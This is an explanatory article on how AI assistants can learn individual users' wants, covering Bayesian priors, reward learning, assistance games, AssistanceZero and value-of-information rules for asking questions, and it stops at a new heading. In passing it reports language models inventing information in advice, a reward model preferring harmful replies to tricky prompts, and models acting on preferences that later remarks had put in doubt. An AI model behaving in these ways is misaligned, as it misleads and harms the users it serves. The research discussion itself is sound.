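# When an AI assistant should ask, experiment or defer to find out what its user wants

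## What can training settle about a user, and what is left for deployment?

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a person's requests, such as drafting letters, looking things up, buying things and making bookings. To do this well, it needs to estimate what the person wants. Part of that estimate comes from training, when developers fit the program to large amounts of text and to other people's judgements. The rest has to come from deployment, when a particular person uses the assistant. Economists and computer scientists have long studied how software can learn what a particular person wants, which they call preference elicitation. Most of their systems were far simpler than a language model, but their terms still apply.

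Suppose a user types "Book me a train to the coast" and nothing else. An assistant can fill many of the gaps from its training. Most people prefer shorter journeys, lower fares and fewer changes, and someone who writes on a Friday morning probably has the weekend in mind. But the assistant can't learn from any amount of text about travellers in general whether this one would travel an extra ninety minutes to save £26.

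### Putting numbers on wants and on beliefs

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for a given person. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) sets the best possible outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, and uses hypothetical bets to place the others between them. If a user is indifferent between taking the slow train for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of the best journey and a 20% chance of the worst, the slow train has utility 0.8 for that user. The expected utility of a decision is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

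The assistant does not know a new user's utility function, but it can assign probabilities to several candidates. Suppose a direct train to the coast takes two hours and costs £48, while a slow one takes three and a half hours and costs £22. Suppose also that travellers are either time-minded, with a utility of 0.9 for the direct train and 0.4 for the slow one, or price-minded, with utilities of 0.5 and 0.8. If 70% of the people in the training data were time-minded, the assistant starts with a 70% belief that a new user is time-minded too. Such starting beliefs, learned from other people and fixed when training ends, are called the population prior. On the prior alone, the direct train has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, compared with 0.52 for the slow one.

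Now the assistant finds that on an earlier trip this user had a similar choice and took the slow train. To update its beliefs with Bayes' rule, it multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The assistant assumes that price-minded people take the slow train 80% of the time and time-minded people 20% of the time. Such assumptions about how a person with given wants would speak, answer and act make up its user model. The price-minded hypothesis gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the time-minded one 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. After rescaling, the revised belief, called the posterior, is a 63% probability that the user is price-minded, up from 30%. Both trains now have an expected utility of about 0.65. A second choice of the same kind would raise the probability to 87% and put the slow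 train ahead, at 0.75 to 0.55.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, applies the same rule to a continuous range of utility functions. He also points out that averaging over these functions depends on the assumption that they share a common scale.

### One population, one draw

Real tastes vary by degree, and the usual model of them has two levels. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) sets it out for choices such as the one between trains. At the individual level, the utility of an option to user *i* is a weighted sum of its features, such as minutes and pounds, plus a random term for anything the features omit. Each user has their own weights, βᵢ. At the population level, these weights are drawn from a normal distribution. Its mean μ gives the typical weights, and its covariance Σ describes how widely people differ and which tastes go together.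 Training estimates μ and Σ, along with other general parameters such as the user model. A new user's βᵢ is one draw from this distribution, and only evidence from that user can narrow down its value.

More training data cannot narrow the uncertainty about a new user below the variation between people. Suppose the weight people put on speed has variance σ² across the population, and developers measure it exactly in *N* people. Their estimate of the average has variance σ²/*N*, which approaches zero as *N* grows. But the error in predicting the next person's weight has variance σ² + σ²/*N*. If σ² is 1, this is 1.1 after ten people and 1.001 after a thousand, and it never falls below 1.

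In *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, Revelt and Train (1999) simulated customers and gave their estimation procedure the exact population distribution of tastes, as if it had infinite training data. They then measured how far its estimate of each customer's tastes fell from the truth. With no observed choices from the customer, the average error was 0.8, on a scale where tastes have a standard deviation of 1. The error fell to about 0.72 after one choice, 0.45 after ten, 0.35 after twenty and 0.25 after fifty.

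Revelt and Train then studied 361 real households choosing between electricity suppliers. The average household disliked long contracts, but one household's choices implied that it would pay extra for one. When the model used each household's earlier choices, the average probability it gave to the household's actual last choice rose from 0.35 to 0.50. But for 101 households that probability fell, by 0.11 on average. They suggest that the last choice sometimes involved a trade-off that was absent from the earlier ones, so evidence from an individual helps mainly with predicting the kind of decision it came from.

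How much is left to learn about a person varies greatly with the subject. Arcanjo and colleagues fitted the two-level model to several surveys and tested it on 100 new people from each survey, before and after it had been given some of their choices.

| Choice | People behind the prior | Correct from the prior alone | Correct after the person's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 1,091 | 68.5% | 77.0% (six choices) |
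| Everyday trips in London | 1,204 | 71.1% | 83.9% (three choices) |
| Beer in US shops | 1,191 | 46.1% | 78.3% (five choices) |
| New cars in China | 348 | 50.5% | 55.3% (twelve choices) |

A few choices may have revealed so much about a beer shopper because buying no beer was one of the options. The Chinese car buyers were still hard to predict after twelve choices. Background facts can partly replace observed choices. In London, knowing things such as a person's age, driving licence and household cars raised the starting accuracy from 71.1% to 78.3%, while comparable facts in Switzerland added less than two percentage points.

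Training also determines how much the assistant can learn from each answer. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) used complete user profiles to learn which preferences about explanations tend to occur together, such as a liking for detail and a liking for worked examples. They scored replies on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user. Replies aimed at the average user scored 72 to 82. Asking each user five questions raised the scores to between 77 and 87, but without the learned correlations, the questions barely helped. The users were simulated and answered tersely and consistently, so the figures for real people may differ. Still, knowledge of the average user provided most of the benefit of full knowledge, and it fell short mainly for people unlike the average.

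A language model can substitute, imperfectly, for the population survey. Arcanjo and colleagues had a fairly small open model guess each Swiss traveller's trade-offs from a short profile, and its guesses predicted 62.5% of choices. The model also gave a range for each guess, but the ranges were so narrow that the researchers had to widen them about sixteenfold before the traveller's own choices could shift the estimate at a reasonable pace. An assistant with such a narrow prior would be overconfident about a new user and slow to revise its guesses.

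*Co-Exploration and Co-Exploitation via Shared Structure in Multi-Task Bandits* (Mukherjee, Lebedeva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes population-level uncertainty, which shrinks as more users arrive, from individual-level uncertainty, which shrinks through repeated contact with the same user. It separates both from noise, the variation that would remain even if the assistant knew the user's tastes exactly. Reward learning, in which developers fit a model of what people want and then optimise behaviour against it, mainly reduces population-level uncertainty. In an assistance game, where the human and the assistant share a goal that only the human knows, the assistant keeps learning about the individual while it helps.

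### Other kinds of uncertainty that look similar

Whether engineering works will close the coastal line on Saturday is a fact about the world, which an assistant can learn from a timetable but not by asking about the user's tastes. Facts about the user's life are easier to confuse with wants because, like wants, they come to light only in deployment. For example, two people with identical utility functions need different trains if one of them has a sprained ankle. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) describes someone who asks whether to take a job offer without mentioning that their partner has just lost a job.

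Storing facts about the user is the obvious remedy, but it can lead an assistant to make up more information and point out less of what it still doesn't know. Litvak and Liu tested five language models, since overtaken by newer ones, on 30 requests for advice from invented people. Stored facts raised the share of replies containing made-up information from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%, depending on the model, and every model pointed out fewer missing facts. Giving the models a list of the kinds of thing they might not know, such as health, deadlines and dependants, roughly doubled the number of relevant gaps they raised.

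Learning more about a user's preferences does not resolve uncertainty about what is right for everyone. If the cheapest fare requires a student card that the user does not hold, knowing more about the user's taste for cheap fares does not help the assistant decide whether to book it. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that models should adapt to the individual on matters such as formality, detail and directness, within safety constraints that hold for all users. People will dispute the boundary between what should adapt and what should hold for everyone, and the training data do not mark it.

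When people disagree in rating a model's answers, some of the disagreement may be noise, some may be moral disagreement, and some is ordinary difference in preference. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) usefully separates rater disagreement from uncertainty caused by too little training data, but still treats the ratings as noisy readings of a single reward. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, and a model trained on the average serves the 60%. A two-level model would keep both groups in the prior and leave the user's group to be inferred during deployment.

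Sometimes the user has not made up their mind, but the two-level model assumes that a definite β exists, and in Boutilier's version it never changes during the conversation. Chajewska and colleagues report that different elicitation methods produce very different results for the same person, and that answers are least reliable near the point of indifference. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) follows an imaginary user who says she likes savoury food, later mentions exploring the local bakeries, and finally says she has come to enjoy something sweet. When she mentions the bakeries, she may be wavering, or her tastes may already have changed without her saying so. The two cases look the same to the assistant, but more evidence would settle what she prefers only in the second.

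### Four things the assistant can do

The assistant can act on its best guess. If it has only the prior, it books the direct train. This will sometimes be a mistake. In the example there is a 30% chance that the user is price-minded and would have been better off by 0.3, so the expected loss is 0.09. The user may then offer a correction, an unprompted statement that the result is not what they wanted, but by then the ticket may not be refundable. Chajewska and colleagues describe a more serious case. Doctors who used a single "universal" utility function recommended prenatal testing for every woman over 35, although the tests carry a risk of miscarriage and women differ greatly in how they weigh that risk. Language models also tend to act. Across the eight that Dey and colleagues tested, 59% of replies mainly acted on the remembered preference even when later remarks had put it in doubt.

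The assistant can ask the user what they want. Any question it asks for this purpose is a query, and a query about a request already made, such as "Would you take a slower train to save £26?", is a clarifying question. Boutilier counts the mental effort of answering, the time taken and the computation against every query. These add up quickly in the prenatal decision, which has more than 70 possible outcomes, because the traditional method needs a series of questions for each. The assistant weighs them against the value of information, which is the expected improvement in its decision from learning something before it decides.

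The assistant can experiment by choosing an action partly because the user's reaction will reveal what they want. For a short trip where little is at stake, it might book the slow train and see whether the user complains. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a system that recommends diets to people whose metabolism it cannot observe. One of its three plans is never the best for anyone, but a person's response to it shows which of the other two would suit them. To find this out, the system has to put the person on an inferior plan for a while. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that in medicine such trials can harm patients or damage their trust, and that some patients will drop out.

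The assistant can also defer to the user. It can show both trains and let the user pick one, or, if the user has already chosen the slow train, leave that booking alone even though its own estimate favours the direct one. Deferring can look much like asking on the screen, but an assistant that asks uses the answer to update its beliefs and then makes the booking it judges best. When it defers, the user's choice is final. Deferring gives the user back work they wanted to hand off, and fares may rise while the assistant waits. It also leaves the user's mistakes uncorrected, such as choosing a slow route with a connection that is too tight to make.

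## What does an assistant gain by staying uncertain after training?

An assistant can leave training with a fixed view of what its users want, or it can keep learning from each user as it works. Reward learning usually produces the fixed view. People compare or rate a model's outputs, developers use those judgements to fit a reward model that scores outputs, and they then train the assistant to produce high-scoring ones. Chatbot developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Once deployed, the assistant behaves as if the scores were each user's own utilities.

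Suppose the developers of the train-booking assistant ask travellers to rate both trains and then average the ratings. With 70% of travellers time-minded, the direct train scores 0.78 and the slow one 0.52, the same as under the population prior. But time-minded travellers value the direct train at 0.9 and price-minded travellers value it at 0.5, so 0.78 is no individual traveller's utility. An assistant that takes 0.78 as this user's utility has no reason to ask anything, because no answer could change a score it treats as known. If it keeps the 70/30 belief instead, it can take into account that acting on the prior loses 0.09 on average. Staying uncertain can therefore gain at most 0.09 here, before subtracting any utility lost in finding out what the user wants.

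### What pooled comparisons leave out

Developers usually collect comparisons rather than numerical ratings, and pooled comparisons can favour something that hardly anyone strongly wants. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader and summaries of three lengths.

| Utility of a summary | Short | Medium | Long |
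|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium is the worst length on average. Suppose that each reader compares two summaries and always picks the one they like more. Types A and C pick medium over short, and types B and C pick medium over long, so medium wins two-thirds of its comparisons with either rival. A reward model fitted to these choices gives medium the highest score. Shirali and colleagues use a noisier and more common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of picking one option over another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in utility. Medium then wins only 50.3% of its comparisons, but it still comes first. An assistant that maximises the score will write medium-length summaries for everyone, which gives types A and B a utility of 1 when they could have had 4.

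Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method does this in general. They call the cause hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. With hidden context, the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. A comparison records which option won but gives little information about how much the rater cared.

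In the main example given by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of customers lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, but it loses four comparisons in five. If the low-income students gained only 3 units, the average would be −0.2, but the comparisons would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no amount of such data can always recover the average utility. They also find that when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the fitted scores do rank the options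 by average utility.

The ranking can also depend on which options the raters saw. Shirali and colleagues used a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, on a four-point scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Borda count ranked the third answer on the scale first, although it was each political group's second or third choice. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as the alternative produced a different winner.

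*The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes the same omission in terms of the two-level model of tastes: existing pipelines fit one utility u(x) to each output x, even though the choices come from people with utilities u(x; β) and different values of β. It matters whether opinions vary between people or within one person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) cites results from Dumoulin and colleagues showing that a model trained on one rater who likes short and long texts but nothing in between behaves very differently from a model trained on two raters, one who likes short texts and one who likes long ones. An assistant could satisfy the single rater with a short or a long text, but with two raters it would have to find out which one it was serving.

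Developers can preserve some of the disagreement between raters in the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each output a range of possible utilities instead of one score. They tested them on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful a reply was and others how harmless, but the models had no labels showing which was which. Wide ranges showed where the two aims conflicted. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A model that scored each reply near the bottom of its range preferred it 13% of the time and was only two points less accurate at judging helpfulness. A range helps a system be cautious where people disagree, but it doesn't show which side the current user is on.

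### The assistance game

Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) introduced assistance games under other names. In the notation of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, with H for the human and R for the assistant (originally a robot), the game has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world, such as which trains have seats left and what the user has booked;
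- two sets of actions, Aᴴ and Aᴿ, which can include sending messages;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a pair of actions;
- a set Θ of reward parameters, where each θ stands for one thing the user might want;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players receive;
- a prior P₀ over the first state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

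A draw from P₀ fixes θ, and only the human sees it. In the train example, Θ has two members, time-minded and price-minded, and P₀ gives them 70% and 30%. The human chooses actions by a rule πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ). The assistant's rule πᴿ(aᴿ | h) can depend only on the history h of earlier states and actions. The two rules together earn

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)],

the expected sum of discounted rewards. The formula contains no bonus for learning θ. Information about the user has value only if it leads to better actions later. The reward also depends on what the user really wants and not on the user's approval, so in theory the assistant gains nothing by fooling the user.

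The game is hard to solve for both players at once, because a human who knows that the assistant is watching may choose actions partly to teach it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, treats this incentive to teach as a main difference between assistance games and older methods that learn what people want by watching them. Researchers often simplify the problem by fixing πᴴ, which then serves as the assistant's user model. The human becomes part of the environment, and the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which it cannot observe part of the state, in this case θ. After each human action, the assistant updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule, as in the train example, with πᴴ giving the probability of the action for each θ. A solution to the POMDP values each of the assistant's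 actions by its immediate reward and by what the assistant will be able to do with the information that follows. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this approach to conversation, with the user's possible intents written in ordinary language.

### Learning and acting in a single plan

Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Shah explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL. He describes a reward-learning system as two modules, one that interacts with people and estimates the reward, and another that acts on the estimate. In an assistance game, a single policy does both jobs.

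A reward-learning system can be uncertain too, because the estimate that passes between its modules may be a whole probability distribution. But if the acting module will learn nothing more, it maximises expected reward by averaging R over its beliefs about θ. This gives one fixed reward function, and the module behaves exactly as if it knew that function to be the true one. Uncertainty changes what an assistant does only if the assistant can learn more before some later decision and takes this into account now.

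Shah and colleagues also show that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two separate phases, one for communicating and one for acting. An assistant without this restriction can still do anything a restricted one can, so its best policy is at least as good, as long as the prior and the user model are right.

In Shah's example of the difference, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make it, wait for Alice to come home, ask her, and then add the filling.

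To see what the plan is worth, suppose it is five o'clock and Alice gets home at half past six. Making the crust takes an hour, and filling and baking the pie takes another half-hour. The robot gives apple a probability of 40%, and blueberry and cherry 30% each. The pie Alice wants is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 2, and each half-hour she has to wait subtracts 1. There is only enough flour for one crust. Adding cinnamon to the crust would raise the value of the pie she wants from 10 to 11 if it is apple, but lower it to 6 if it is blueberry or cherry.

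| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Bake an apple pie with cinnamon now | 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 2 | 5.6 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then start | 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 10 − 3 | 7.4 |
| Make a cinnamon crust, ask, then fill it | 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 6 − 1 | 7.0 |
| Make a plain crust, ask, then fill it | 10 − 1 | 9.0 |

A robot that acts on a finished estimate bakes the apple pie, and one that must finish learning before it acts stands idle until half past six. Only a robot that can plan to ask a question partway through its work finds the plan worth 9, in which it keeps the crust plain because it expects Alice to answer later. Running the learning and acting modules again after she answers would not fully solve the problem, because the acting module would already have added cinnamon at five o'clock. If p is the probability that Alice wants apple, baking the apple pie at once has an expected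 value of 11p + 2(1 − p), so the robot should do that only if p is above about 78%, where this value exceeds 9.

A combined policy also asks fewer pointless questions. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function. It asks what time they like dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Every answer would give it information about θ, but only the answer about dinner will affect what it is likely to do this week. A robot that takes its likely tasks into account can ask about dinner now and leave the other questions until they become relevant.

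The same policy can learn from what people do while it helps them. In another of Shah's examples, the robot is loading the dishwasher when it sees someone collecting the ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl. A reward-learning robot could help only with the next pie, after watching someone bake the first from start to finish.

Shah qualifies the comparison in two ways. It concerns how a deployed system behaves, not how developers train it, and they could train either kind of system with human feedback. It is also between ideal agents. Shah and colleagues used mathematics to ask what an optimal agent would do and left aside how to build one.

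### AssistanceZero

Before 2025, most of the assistance games that researchers had solved were small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted goals as varied as those of real users, so they built a block-building game based on Minecraft and gave the human a house plan that the assistant could not see. The world measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks and has ten block types, more than 20,000 possible actions and about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1. The assistant can help with some jobs, such as digging the foundation, while knowing little of the plan, but it needs to know much more to help with the final decorations.

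PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Even the best of several modified versions built only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated the assistant's predicting from its acting. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the human's next action. It updates these predictions as the human builds and uses them to search through possible sequences of moves, much as chess programs do. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house, and the human needed 158 actions instead of 200.

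The simulated user matters as much as the algorithm. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight user models. The two based on the assumption that people act almost optimally produced the worst assistants. These user models finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real players finished 42%. The best assistants came from user models that combined imitation of real players with some planning. The imitation data came from only five people and 18 building sessions.

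Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two others. The first resembled an autocomplete tool and acted only when it was confident of the human's next move. They trained the second further to imitate an expert human helper. These were the results with the best simulated human.

| Assistant | Actions by the human | Built by the assistant | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | 90.0% |
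| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% | 89.8% |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 92.6% |

Sixteen people then took part in a study. After a practice round, each built the same house four times in random order: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The way AssistanceZero handled corrections impressed several participants. Once, it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

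These results show that an assistant can act usefully while uncertain about a very large number of possible goals. They are weaker evidence that assistance beats reward learning, because neither rival used a learned reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF suits the game badly, since a rater can hardly judge whether a single step to the left was better than a step up. The imitation assistant also learned from only nine sessions of expert help. The players could not talk to any of the assistants, so the study covers learning from actions and corrections but not from questions.

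Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar recipe for language models. Messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would be the goals. One language model would simulate the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained on whole conversations would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, which it lacks when raters score each reply separately.

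### Learning to work together over many rounds

So far the assistant has known how its user behaves. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who have to develop an understanding over repeated rounds. In each round the human has a want θ, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The human's action earns reward directly and also signals what the human wants, but at first the assistant does not know what the signals mean.

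To measure how well the pair does, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define assistance regret. They take the best pair of fixed rules in hindsight, one telling the human what to do for each want and the other telling the assistant how to respond to each action. The regret is a fraction α of the total reward that those rules would have earned, minus the reward that the pair actually earned:

regret = α × max over (πᴴ, πᴿ) of Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πₜᴴ, πₜᴿ; θₜ).

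The results use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best rules would have earned 900 points over 1,000 rounds, the benchmark is about 569, and a pair that earned 500 has a regret of about 69.

With ten possible wants, ten human actions and ten responses, there are 10²⁰ pairs of rules, too many to search. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found efficient algorithms whose regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two players agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to rules for the assistant, this bound improves to about T^(1/2). Cutting the average shortfall to a tenth then takes roughly 100 times as many rounds, instead of 10,000 times. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 0.63 in every game unless RP = NP, which would mean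 that fast randomised methods exist for a large class of problems that seem to have none.

The guarantees hold only if the human cooperates by following an algorithm too. The human must work out a good joint plan from what they wanted in the past, and change it rarely so that the assistant can catch up. Real users don't do this. The practical lesson may be that the shared code is valuable. For a language model, that code could be ordinary language, since both sides know it before they interact.

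### Hard planning and wrong assumptions about users

A common objection to assistance games is that nobody can solve them at a realistic size. Exact planning in a POMDP means considering every belief the assistant might come to hold, and the number of these grows very quickly. AssistanceZero uses approximation instead, and its success in a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals has weakened the objection considerably. Some games can also be solved exactly with less computation. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class in which a single human action can reveal the goal, so the robot can find an exact solution by planning as if all its uncertainty will end after one step.

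Their example also shows how much the robot's inference depends on its user model. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. For shape X, the next block has to go beside the tower, while for shape Y it can go beside the tower or on top. The human wants X and places a block at the side. A robot that assumes people build as if they were alone reasons that someone who wanted Y would have done the same half the time. If its prior for X was b, its posterior is 2b/(1 + b). A prior of 25% therefore rises only to 40%, and the robot builds Y. The human could not have prevented this with any available action. A robot that expects people to choose informative actions reasons that someone who wanted Y would have put the block on top, so it builds X.

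But it is risky to expect signals from users who don't send them. Hadfield-Menell shows that when the human is still finding out which option is best, a pair with an agreed code can learn as fast as possible. If the human uses one code and the assistant reads another, the results can be arbitrarily bad. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that looks for signals at least responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over it even when the model is inaccurate. This seems right for their blocks, but Hadfield-Menell's result means it can't be guaranteed in general.

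A more cautious reply is to be uncertain about the user model as well. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski have the assistant infer people's biases along with their rewards, and let it give advice while the human makes the decisions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* addresses the problem in testing by giving the assistant a user model that is deliberately different from the simulated user it interacts with.

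More realistic user models make the planning harder, however. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied people who are still learning what they like. The usual assumption that people choose nearly optimally can fail for them. According to a retrospective on the project, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, the best policy for the robot was hard to find because the robot had to track everything the person might have come to believe from experience, not just a few fixed tastes.

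Staying uncertain also helps only with possibilities the assistant has considered. If a traveller cares about a forward-facing seat and Θ covers only minutes and pounds, no amount of evidence will lead the assistant to the right answer. Hadfield-Menell shows that an assistant with such a gap in its model can keep making mistakes indefinitely. Reward learning has a worse form of this weakness, since he also proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimising any fixed but incomplete description of what a person wants can cause losses without limit.

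*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. An assistance game can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If some values cannot be measured on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the assistant is trying to estimate something that does not exist. This matters more for someone choosing between a career and caring for a parent than for someone choosing between £26 and ninety minutes, which most people can do when they have to. Faced with the harder choice, an assistant built on this model would treat the person's hesitation as a noisy signal of a settled preference, and might keep asking questions to find out what that preference was.

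## When is a question worth its cost?

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants can ask instead of guessing, but every question takes some of the user's time and patience. Under decision theory, the assistant estimates how much better it will do if it asks first and acts on the answer than if it acts now. It should ask if that improvement outweighs the time and patience the question takes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer and applies it to assistants that recommend flights and shop online.

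### The rule

The value of information of a question *q* is

VoI(q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) · maxₐ E[U(a, θ) | r] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)],

and the assistant should ask *q* if VoI(q) > c(q). The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is what the user wants;
- *a* is an action the assistant could take, such as booking a particular train;
- U(a, θ) is the utility of that action to a user who wants θ;
- E[U(a, θ)] is the average of that utility over the assistant's current beliefs about θ, and maxₐ picks the action with the highest average;
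- *r* is a possible answer, and P(r | q) is the probability that the assistant gives to hearing it;
- E[U(a, θ) | r] is the same average over the assistant's beliefs after it has heard *r*;
- c(q) is the cost of asking, in the same units as U.

If several questions pass the test, the assistant asks the one whose value exceeds its cost by the most. By the assistant's own estimate, a question's value before subtracting its cost is never negative, because the assistant could ignore the answer and do what it was already going to do. But if its user model is wrong about how people answer, it can misread a reply and make a worse decision than it would have made without asking.

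Suppose the train-booking assistant now works in a university town, where 70% of travellers prefer cheap trains and 30% prefer fast ones. This time the utilities are on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | User prefers cheap trains | User prefers fast trains |
|---|---|---|
| Book the cheap train | 10 | 2 |
| Book the fast train | 4 | 10 |

For a new user, booking the cheap train has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and booking the fast one has an expected utility of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8, so acting now is worth 7.6. If the assistant asks which kind of train the user prefers and gets a truthful answer, it will book the right train and get a utility of 10, so the question is worth 10 − 7.6 = 2.4. If the assistant is already 95% sure that the user prefers cheap trains, acting now is worth 9.6 and the question is worth only 0.4.

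Users sometimes misread a question or answer carelessly. Suppose their answers are right 80% of the time. The assistant will hear "cheap" with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. That answer makes it 90% sure that the user prefers cheap trains, and booking one is worth about 9.23. If it hears "fast", which has a probability of 0.38, the probability that the user prefers cheap trains falls to 37%, and booking the fast train is worth about 7.79. The average is 0.62 × 9.23 + 0.38 × 7.79, or about 8.68, so the question is worth about 1.08.

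The same calculation for other starting beliefs gives these values:

| Probability that the user prefers cheap trains | Best booking now | Value of acting now | Value of a truthful answer | Value of an answer that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Fast | 8.2 | 1.8 | 0.32 |
| 50% | Fast | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 57% | Either | 6.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 70% | Cheap | 7.6 | 2.4 | 1.08 |
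| 95% | Cheap | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the assistant starts out 95% sure that the user prefers cheap trains, the less reliable answer is worth nothing. Even if the user said "fast", the assistant would still be 83% sure of that preference and would book the same train. Answers would have to be right more than 93% of the time for the question to have any value. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) gives the general condition that an observation is useful only if it can change which option looks best. It must be able to raise the estimated value of another option above that of the current best, or lower that of the current best below the runner-up's.

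The value of a question also depends on what else the assistant could do. If the railway sold a flexible ticket worth 9 to both kinds of traveller, the assistant could buy one without asking, and a truthful answer would add only 1 point. If the user can undo a wrong booking with little trouble or expense, acting first is also worth more than the table shows.

People seem to follow a rough version of this rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to imagine, for example, tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. If the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, participants tended to list everything when there were few drinks and to ask what the customer wanted when there were many. In a second experiment, people rated how likely they were to ask before carrying out a request. A mistake could be trivial, such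 as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, or serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People were more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, but the estimated effect was only about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Having two possible cabinets instead of one raised the rating by about 20 points, but a third cabinet made no further difference. Under the rule, the third cabinet should have raised the rating again, because a blind guess is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three.

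### Why information gain misleads

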